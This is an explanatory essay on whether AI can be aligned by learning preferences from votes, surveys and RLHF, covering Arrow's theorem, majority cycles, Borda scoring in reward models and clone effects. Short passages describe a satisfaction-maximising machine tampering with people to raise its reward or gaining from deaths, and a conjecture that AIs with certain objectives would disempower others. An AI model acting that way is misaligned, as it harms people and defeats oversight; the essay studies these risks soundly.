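# Can an AI learn what people want from elections and surveys?

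## The idea of steering a machine by votes and surveys

One proposal for controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to build it to do what people want, and to have it learn what they want through opinion polls, satisfaction surveys or regular elections. People answer a question about what they want or how content they are, and some rule combines their answers into a single ranking or score. The machine then takes the actions it predicts will rank or score highest. After people have had some experience of the results, they answer again and the process repeats.

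The proposal is part of research on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. It also draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine many opinions into one decision, which spans economics, philosophy and political science.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have used people's votes to steer an AI on a small scale. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted an AI to design a scheme for redistributing money that people would vote for. They had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, the players chose how many coins to pay into a common fund, the fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution scheme set how much each player got back. In most groups, one player started with more coins than the other three. The researchers trained neural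 networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward, to find the scheme that won the most votes from these imitations. New players tried this scheme and a rival, then voted on which to play again, and the researchers used their behaviour in the next round of modelling.

The AI's scheme took 66 per cent of the vote against an equal split of the fund and 61 per cent against a scheme that paid players in proportion to the coins they put in. It won 54.5 per cent against its closest rival, which paid players according to the share of their own starting coins that they contributed. The AI's scheme resembled this rival, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. It also beat human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an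 hour and paid £2 for every vote they won.

This is good evidence that optimising for votes can work when the choice is narrow. But the conditions were favourable. Each ballot offered only two schemes, so picking the winner by counting votes was straightforward, and the voters had just played under both. People voting on public policy seldom have just two options or recent experience of each.

### Why the proposal attracts

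Part of the appeal is that designers do not have to choose the values themselves. Koster and colleagues say they trained on votes because an AI with built-in values may simply carry the preferences of AI researchers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds three motives for leaving the choice to society. Some people think it only fair that the people a machine affects should have a say in what it does. Some designers would rather leave the ethics to society than work it out themselves. Others expect a crowd to judge better than any one person, though Baum points out that "better" then needs a standard that does not come from the crowd.

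Baum doubts that designers can avoid the choice. Before the machine starts, somebody has to decide whose views count, how to find them out and how to combine them. A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers ignores the views of everyone else who lives with its pollution. Designers can't leave these decisions to a vote either, because someone must first decide who can vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the right to vote because men voted to give it to them. The objection seems right, although designers who use votes do make fewer choices than designers who write down a complete moral code. The choices that remain can still be important.

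Votes and surveys also appeal because they allow correction. Voters can remove a government that disappoints them, and a machine guided by repeated surveys can likewise drop a policy that people turn out to dislike. OpenAI has tried a modest version of this with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A separate model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the model's earlier training used data about human preferences. Where the two rankings differed, staff and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec. The company adopted some, put off others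 and rejected the rest.

OpenAI treats this exercise as part of a continuing process, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document. But the public did not steer, because OpenAI made the final decision through internal review and did not check with the participants that the proposed changes matched what they had meant. Asking people repeatedly also corrects mistakes only if they can still notice a mistake from one round and object in the next, and no exercise of this size could test whether they can.

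### Where it came from

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early version of this idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued that fixed laws could not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and the machine would find the loopholes. He suggested that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that ability into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Like a satisfaction survey, this would measure how happy people are, but by observing them instead of asking them. Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

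Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to taking people's present wishes at face value. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) tells the story of Fred, who wants a diamond that lies in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B but hands over box A as asked has not helped Fred. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad way to guide a powerful AI for the same reason, because what people decide often differs from what they would want if they understood the matter. He proposed working instead from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He still shared the democratic starting point, and held that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also granted that the story gives one human little licence to overrule another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend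 should leave it there, because people are bad at judging what others "really" want and too fond of interfering.

Hibbard later found a different fault in his own idea. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that a machine rewarded for human satisfaction could raise its reward by altering people so that they became easier to satisfy. His repaired design comes close to the full loop. In the version that Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out, the machine begins by learning a model of each person, without acting on the world. It then puts possible futures to these modelled people, and each of them gives every future a value between 0 and 1. For *n* people, the score of a future *h* is the average

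U(*h*) = [u₁(*h*) + u₂(*h*) + … + uₙ(*h*)] / *n*,

where u₁(*h*) is the value that the first modelled person gives to *h*, and so on. The machine acts to bring about futures with high scores. Because no one can add more than 1 or less than 0 to the sum, Hibbard compares the arrangement to "one person, one vote".

Two details answer the earlier worries. The values come from people as they are now, so the machine gains nothing by changing them into people who are easier to please. Anyone the machine predicts will be dead stays in the average as a 0, so the machine also gains nothing from the deaths of dissatisfied people. The machine also relearns everyone's values periodically. Hibbard argues for this by saying that few people today would want a world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and that later generations will feel the same about present values.

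Hibbard notes two differences from an ordinary democracy. Models of people cast the votes, because there are far too many possible futures for real people to judge. The machine also predicts what each course of action would lead to, which democracies leave to the voters. The design would therefore deal with Fred's mistake about the boxes if the predictions and the models of people are accurate.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) notes that Russell was by then writing of "preferences" instead of "values", and points out how much his own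 designs and Russell's have in common.

On Russell's account, a high score from a person is evidence about what the machine should maximise, rather than the thing to maximise, and the evidence may be poor. A machine built this way would lose information by tampering with the people who score it, as a scientist would by tampering with an instrument. Russell's approach allows for mistaken ballots, but the machine then needs a theory of how people's answers relate to what they want, which Russell admits is hard. For example, an observer who took every chess move as a sign of what the player wanted would conclude that the loser had meant to lose.

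### Terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, as when a resident prefers a new library to a new car park. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person, whichever theory of welfare is right. People can prefer things that are bad for them. A smoker, for example, can prefer another cigarette to none and be worse off for having it. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values.

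*Ordinal* information gives only the order of the options, as when the resident puts the library first, a playground second and the car park third. *Cardinal* information also gives the size of the gaps, as when the resident gives the library 9, the playground 8 and the car park 1. OpenAI's participants gave both kinds when they ranked whole responses and rated separate criteria for a good response. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that a plus or minus sign in these ratings meant "do this" or "avoid this", and a number from 0 to 10 showed how much the participant cared.

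An *aggregation rule* is any method that turns many people's answers into one collective ranking, choice or score. The simplest example is a majority vote between two options. With three options, the choice of rule can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner from the same 23 ballots. The first rule awards points for each place on the ballot. The second eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again. The third compares the options in pairs and, where the majorities conflict, sets aside the narrowest.

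Developers have widely used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores each response by how much people are predicted to like it. It might give 2.1 to a clear answer and −0.4 to a rude one. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, and some keep collecting comparisons during the training.

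Conitzer and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the comparisons and that departures from it are noise. When people disagree because they want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to applying an aggregation rule that nobody openly chose.

### What an answer might be

A vote or survey answer can express a choice between options, such as picking plan B from several plans. It can also report satisfaction, such as rating the town's services 7 out of 10, or give permission to act, such as allowing the council to go ahead with plan B.

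Choices, satisfaction reports and permission call for different treatment. A machine can learn from a choice how a person ranks the options on offer, but not how that person's life is going. It can learn from a satisfaction report how satisfied the person is, but not which plan would make them more satisfied. Permission differs from both because it can hold even when the person is mistaken. A patient's refusal of an operation stands whether or not the operation would help, and a surgeon may not treat it as weak evidence and carry on. If Fred's request for box A is a clue to what he wants, it looks like a mistake to put right. If it sets the limit of what he has allowed the helper to do, the helper may tell him about box B but may not decide for him.

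### The budget example

Suppose that an AI allocates a town's yearly budget. There are three spending plans, A, B and C, and each of the town's 100 residents ranks them:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

The AI has only these rankings, without scores or reasons. It must choose a plan, and it will ask the residents again next year. Whether it can rely on their answers depends on three questions.

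The residents may have no collective preference for the AI to find, and Arrow's theorem limits every rule for building one from rankings alone. The plan that wins the vote, or that gets the best satisfaction scores afterwards, may not be the one that makes the residents' lives better. The same people may also answer differently next year, perhaps because of what the AI did with the money.

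## Arrow's theorem and the missing collective preference

In the budget example, A beats B by 67 to 33, because the 35 residents who put A first and the 32 who put C first all rank A above B. B beats C by 68 to 32. C beats A by 65 to 35, although a consistent ranking would put A above C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a *majority cycle*, in 1785.

Every resident has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the AI combines the rankings. An AI told to do what the majority prefers therefore cannot follow that instruction. If it funds A, 65 residents would rather have C. If it switches to C, 68 would rather have B, and if it switches to B, 67 would rather have A. Better polling would not help, because the AI already knows how everyone ranks the plans.

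Other rules do pick a winner. The *Borda score* gives a plan one point each time a voter ranks another plan below it, so A gets 102 points, B gets 101 and C gets 97. But 65 of the 100 residents prefer C to A, so it is hard to call A the town's preference.

### What Arrow proved

Earlier writers on voting studied the properties of particular rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule might have and asked which rules have them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains.

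Take a finite group of at least two people and a list of at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, with ties allowed. Arrow proved that no aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

- *Any rankings allowed.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *A transitive collective ranking.* The result always ranks all the options, perhaps with ties. If x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
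- *Unanimity.* If everyone ranks x above y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- *No dictator.* There is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Borda scoring always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose six of the 35 residents who rank the plans A, B, C change their order to A, C, B. Every resident still ranks A and C in the same order relative to each other, yet C rises to 103 points and overtakes A, which still has 102.

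### A short proof

A group is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member of the group does, however everyone else ranks them. The proof shows that under any rule that meets the first four conditions, a group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair, and that a single person must be decisive for every pair.

Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G does and everyone else disagrees. Now add a third option, z, and suppose everyone in G ranks the options x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The collective ranking then puts x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so it puts x above z by transitivity. The people outside G could have ranked x and z either way, so by independence G is decisive for x over z, meaning that the collective ranking puts x above z whenever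 everyone in G does. If instead everyone in G ranks the options z, x, y, and everyone else puts x below both z and y, the same reasoning makes G decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps makes G decisive for every pair.

Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Suppose one part ranks three options in the order A, B, C, the other part ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. These are the rankings in the budget example. Everyone in the decisive group ranks B above C, so the collective ranking does too.

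If the collective ranking also puts A above C, only the ABC part wanted that, so by the previous step it is decisive on its own. Otherwise, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B is also above A. Only the BCA part wanted that, so the BCA part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

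Arrow's theorem rules out a method that can find a collective preference for every possible set of rankings and still meet the other conditions. A collective preference can still be easy to find for some sets of rankings. If 90 of the 100 residents had ranked the plans A, B, C, the AI would have had little trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker read the theorem more broadly, as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. On that reading, a machine that looks for the will of the people is looking for something that does not exist.

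### Do the conditions fit a machine?

Arrow required a rule to handle any rankings because people choose the rule before they know the preferences. The same reason applies to an AI whose designers fix the training method before they collect the answers.

A machine that maximises a score ranks options transitively, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. It may not need a complete ranking, since the town's AI only has to choose one plan. A full ranking shows what to choose if the first choice turns out to be impossible, which is how Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, explains Arrow's interest in it. Dropping the requirement for a full ranking does little to avoid Arrow's result, because a similar theorem holds for rules that return only a winner or a set of acceptable options, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. A reward model also has to score any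 response the language model might produce, so in practice it needs something close to a full ranking.

Ordinary training can violate even unanimity, which looks like the easiest condition to meet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) about reward models that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. When fitted in the standard way, such a model can rank one option above another even if everyone prefers the other. The proof uses two options with almost identical features.

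Independence is the most disputed condition. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new collective ranking, and it need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This objection is reasonable for a single decision with a fixed list of options, but weaker when a machine writes the list.

Suppose the AI adds a fourth plan, B2, a slightly worse copy of B that every resident ranks just below B. B now wins with 201 points to A's 169, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and 67 residents still prefer A to B. A machine that can generate endless plans could therefore decide the winner by choosing what else to put on the ballot. If designers use a rule that breaks independence, someone has to control the list of options. A language model has no natural list, because its possible responses are practically unlimited.

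A reward model may not treat two different responses as different options, because it first turns each response into a set of numbers, called a representation, and then scores the representation. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how this affects cycles. In the standard model, the gap between two scores should equal the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. To match the majorities in the budget example, A would have to score 0.71 more than B, B 0.75 more than C, and C 0.62 more than A. The gaps around a loop must add to zero, but these add to 2.08, so no set of scores fits.

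A cruder representation that could not tell A from C would hide the cycle, but it would also hide that most people prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's error has two parts, the information lost by grouping responses together and the misfit that inconsistent majorities cause. As the representation gets finer, the lost information shrinks, but their lower bound on the misfit grows. They tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings and people's judgements of chatbot conversations, among other data, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model trained on a cycle still gives every response a score, so designers could not tell from the scores alone that the majorities conflict.

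### Ways out and their costs

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to limit the rankings that the rule has to handle. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences then do not cycle. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the *median voter*, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats every other option.

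The residents' preferences in the budget example are not single-peaked. If they were, the three options could be arranged on a line so that nobody ranked the middle one last, but each of A, B and C comes last for at least 32 residents. Morreau (2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's original example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

However, the designers must know in advance that a question has this shape, and questions about dividing money often do not. If three equally large districts each want as much money as possible, then whatever the division, two of them would prefer another that takes money from the third and gives it to them.

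Maskin, an economist at Harvard, would still let voters rank the options in any order, but would weaken independence. He argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from considering how strongly people feel. In one example, 45 per cent of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55 per cent rank them y, x, z. Borda scoring puts x first. If the 45 per cent change their ranking to x, y, z, then y comes first, although every voter still ranks x and y in the same order as before. Maskin thinks this is reasonable, because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a bigger gap between x and y.

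Under Maskin's weaker condition, the collective order of x and y must stay the same across two sets of rankings only if each person orders x and y the same way in both sets and places the same number of options between them. Maskin proves that Borda scoring is the only rule that meets this condition along with several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes other rules that meet the weaker condition, so Maskin's result also depends on the other conditions.

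The weaker condition prevents one familiar kind of spoiler, a candidate who takes first-place votes from a similar candidate. It does not prevent the trick with B2, which takes no first places but changes the result because 33 ballots rank it between B and A. Maskin's inference about strength of feeling also assumes that, before the vote, an observer has no reason to treat any option differently from the others. That assumption fails if the machine produces near-copies of a plan it favours.

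A rule could also leave some comparisons open. For example, the AI might rank one plan above another only when every resident prefers it. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, has no dictator, and never produces a cycle. But it gives each resident a veto, and in the budget example it cannot rank any plan above any other. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that rules based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and vetoes.

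The AI could also choose by lottery, for instance by giving each plan a one-in-three chance. More refined versions, such as maximal lotteries, set the chances according to the majorities. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already vary their responses, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side. Over thousands of conversations, a lottery can give each view a share of the answers. But the town gets only one budget a year, and whichever plan the AI draws, about two-thirds of residents would have preferred the same alternative.

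Finally, the AI could ask how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the residents who put A last thought it only slightly worse than C, while A's supporters thought C would be a disaster, that would be a reason to choose A. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Maskin adds that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but we have no similar test of how much they prefer it. This approach therefore depends on comparing strength of preference between people, which the ballots do not let us do.

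### How often majorities cycle

Cycles seem to be very rare in political elections. *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) studied 253 elections in 59 countries, using rankings derived from surveys in which voters rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had a cycle that left it without a majority winner. That cycle may have been a sampling accident, because it disappeared in about 70 per cent of the samples redrawn from the same data. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

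They suspect that ideology explains this, since voters who judge parties by their place on a left–right scale will tend to have single-peaked preferences. Their data show that people give lower ratings to parties further from their own position, but there were too few cycles to test whether ideology is the reason.

Actual ballots show much the same. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a candidate who beat every other candidate head to head. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes an exception, in which Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson. Hutchinson won under the official rule, but Manigo would have won if Resnick had not been on the ballot.

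Outside politics, clear winners are less common. Todd and Volić found one in only 73.62 per cent of 22,309 internet polls. Some of the rest may be ties, which are likely when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts ties separately in a mixed collection that includes sports results and city rankings. In 86 per cent of the collection, one option beat all the others. Another 8 per cent had an option that tied at least once but never lost, and about 6 per cent had neither.

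Failures of independence are more common than cycles, but their size depends on the voting rule. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the order of the other candidates changed when one candidate at a time was removed from 1,070 Scottish local elections. In one 2022 election in Renfrewshire, removing a candidate changed the order by an average of 7 per cent of a complete reversal under Borda scoring, and 27 per cent under the single transferable vote, the system Scotland uses. Across all the elections, Borda scoring was usually the most stable rule.

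These figures cover the full ranking of candidates, and a change lower in the ranking need not affect who wins. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that spoilers almost never changed the winner. The best rule also depends on the test. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covered about 4,000 elections, favoured instant-runoff voting and rules that always elect a candidate who beats each of the others one-on-one.

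So an AI that chose between party programmes would probably encounter few cycles. We can be less confident of this when an AI chooses between jokes, town budgets or answers to open questions, because people may not judge these along a single line.

### Mishra's argument about human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The people who give feedback are the voters, and the outputs they compare are the options. A training method that respects unanimity, independence and transitivity must then give one person all the power. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI through a democratic process, and that companies should therefore disclose the rule they use.

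Mishra introduces this point with an example in which blocs of 30, 45 and 25 per cent rank three outputs 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Output 2 has the most first places, and the majorities form a cycle, with 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1. Mishra wrongly reports that output 1 wins on first places and output 2 wins by majority rule, but the example still shows that majority rule may give no answer.

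The second part of the argument uses the economist Amartya Sen's *liberal paradox*, a theorem that a rule which accepts all possible rankings cannot always respect unanimity and also let at least two people each decide one private matter. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a version of Sen's example, in which a book can go to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

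If Prude may decide whether to read the book, nobody reading beats Prude reading. If Lewd may also decide for himself, Lewd reading beats nobody reading. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, which completes a cycle.

Mishra infers that democratic RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person, and recommends "narrow" alignment, with different models for different groups or tasks. The example is about what an AI should say about a political party. From best to worst, one person ranks the answers "it's complicated", "it is fascist", "it is not fascist". The other ranks them "it is not fascist", "it's complicated", "it is fascist". These rankings do not produce Sen's paradox, because letting each person decide their own comparison gives the order "it is not fascist", "it's complicated", "it is fascist", which is consistent with their only shared preference,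 for "it's complicated" over "it is fascist".

Sen's theorem is sound, but it creates a problem only when people care about what others do or receive. If everyone cared only about the responses they got themselves, an AI could give each person what they wanted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this kind of training. Personalized training cannot remove the problem completely, because people also have views about other people's responses. For example, as the Stanford chapter notes, they may not want anyone to get instructions for building a bomb.

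The argument from Arrow's theorem only partly fits actual training. As the theorem requires, a reward model produces a transitive ranking and has to accept whatever comparisons people make. But common training methods score responses much like Borda scoring, so they do not satisfy independence, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to expect a dictator. Responses also do not form a fixed list of candidates. For these reasons, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on work by Dai and Fleisig, treats Arrow's theorem as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive. Since Arrow's conditions do not transfer directly, the case for personal training rests only on the claim that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

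No rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but Sana and colleagues reply to Mishra that designers can still measure how badly each rule fails and choose one that fails less. Mishra's call for disclosure still holds, because the choice of rule can change which response wins.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not bind AI systems, since they might be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. The paper instead argues from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different people in them. If everyone in a small, very happy population becomes slightly happier, and many people whose lives are barely worth living are added, the outcome does not seem worse. Sharing the welfare equally then seems at least as good. But this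 leaves a huge population with lives barely worth living, which most people think is worse than the original. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned this kind of reasoning into theorems, in which plausible principles form a cycle just as the town's majorities do.

Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people does not avoid the problem, because people's comparisons contain the same conflicts. A learned function that ranks every outcome must still violate one of the principles. Eckersley therefore proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have explicitly uncertain objectives.

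One version leaves some comparisons undecided. It must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided. In the budget example, if the AI accepted that A is better than B and B is better than C, it couldn't leave A and C undecided, because transitivity would put A above C.

The other version gives each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of *n* + 1 steps, the AI cannot keep the chance of error below 1/(*n* + 1) at every step. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any ranking of the three plans must go against at least one of those majorities. The chances of going against each majority therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more.

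An AI with an uncertain objective could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask for human supervision. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while AIs with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove either conjecture. An AI that turned its probabilities into average scores and maximised those would again have a complete ranking, so how it acts on its uncertainty matters as much as the uncertainty itself.

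The proposal makes most sense when there is a right answer that the AI does not yet know. In the budget example, the AI already knows every ranking. If it asks the residents for guidance and they vote the same way, it will get the same cycle. They would have to give it more than rankings, such as how much each plan matters to them or a rule they accept for settling conflicts.

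## The voting rule that training on human feedback applies

RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise, but collecting more data would not remove it. The 65 residents who prefer C to A and the 35 who prefer A to C have made no errors, and asking 10,000 more people like them would not change the split. The fitting method has to resolve the disagreement, and the usual method does so by Borda scoring.

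### From comparisons to Borda scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses, the model predicts that a person will choose y over z with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Developers choose the scores that minimise a total called the *loss*. Each comparison adds

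log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

which is small if the winner scores well above the loser and large if it scores well below.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show what these scores amount to when people disagree. Suppose that each response can have any score at all, and that people compare every pair equally often. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. If the score of y rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of

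Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)],

summed over all the other responses z. At the lowest loss this rate must be zero, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z).

The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of people. The left side is the model's prediction of the same figure. The best-fitting scores therefore predict every Borda score correctly, even if they mispredict individual contests.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself and tied, makes the left side the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. This sum covers the same responses for every y, and it increases with r(y), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

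The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

In the budget example, the fitted rewards are about 0.027 for A, 0.013 for B and −0.040 for C, which rank the options in the same order as the Borda scores. They imply that 48 per cent of residents prefer C to A, although 65 per cent actually do. The gaps between the rewards are tiny because the three majorities nearly cancel, but later training can magnify them. The standard method multiplies the original probability of a response with reward r by e^(kr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The value of k is larger when developers optimise harder, and with k = 100, the odds of A against C grow nearly 800-fold.

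Borda scoring favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a majority likes best. In an example from the 2025 paper *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Three of the five people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6 because nobody puts it last. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers want. Red is a reasonable compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note that critics of Borda scoring object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

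Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before they fit the model, and discard the size of the majority. This gives the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. It would choose blue. In the budget example, each plan wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie.

Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does favour a response that beats all the others when a single evaluator judges each comparison. This is compatible with the Borda result because, with only one judge per pair, that person's answer is the majority answer, and the fit amounts to counting how many pairs each response wins.

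So designers choose a voting rule when they choose how to prepare the data and which loss to minimise. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) builds losses that approximate other rules, including the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the town, that ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 130 of the 300 comparisons. Like Borda scoring, the Copeland and Kemeny rules violate Arrow's independence condition.

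### Near-copies of the same answer

Adding plan B2, a near-copy of B, made B the Borda winner because B gained 100 points against B2, while A gained only 67 and C only 32.

Adding a copy can change the winner even if nobody can tell it from the original. Suppose the AI adds a copy of C instead, and residents choose between C and the copy by tossing a coin. B now has 169 points, C and its copy have 147 each, and A has 137. A has dropped from first place to last because it loses to both C and the copy.

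Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, with many near-copies of each in different wordings. The number of near-copies of each answer in the comparisons is an accident of how developers sampled and filtered the responses, but it can affect the rewards.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method has this weakness and proposes a repair. The repair treats each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. It weights each response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and counts each comparison in proportion to the weights of the two responses. In the paper's illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. With a fourth response very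 close to the third, those two have weights of 0.395 and 0.025, and the other two weights hardly change.

If C and its copy each count for half, A returns to first place. But the repair would not undo the trick with B2, because B would still win even with half-weights. The proof assumes that people value near-identical responses almost equally and so choose between them almost at random, whereas all 100 residents put B2 below B. The repair also needs a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide which differences between responses matter.

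Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages stayed about the same. The experiment demonstrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is, because the researchers designed the data to produce it and no people took part.

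### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers y to z, then y has the higher Borda score, because anyone who ranks z above some third response must also rank y above it. So a reward model that could set each response's score independently would respect unanimity. Real reward models can't, because they calculate every score from the same limited set of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, so a change that improves one score also alters others. Sharing parameters also allows them to score responses that nobody has judged.

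If a reward model's only information about a response is its length, and people usually prefer longer answers, the fitted model will give longer answers higher scores. Adding one false sentence to a good answer would then raise its score, even though everyone would prefer the original.

That failure comes from missing information, and a better description of the responses would fix it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves a more troubling result, that training a model to score responses by a weighted sum of features can violate unanimity. In the counterexample, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents it, some set of weights would rank all six options as the majority does, including one pair on which everyone agrees. But minimising the loss chooses other weights, which put that pair in the wrong order.

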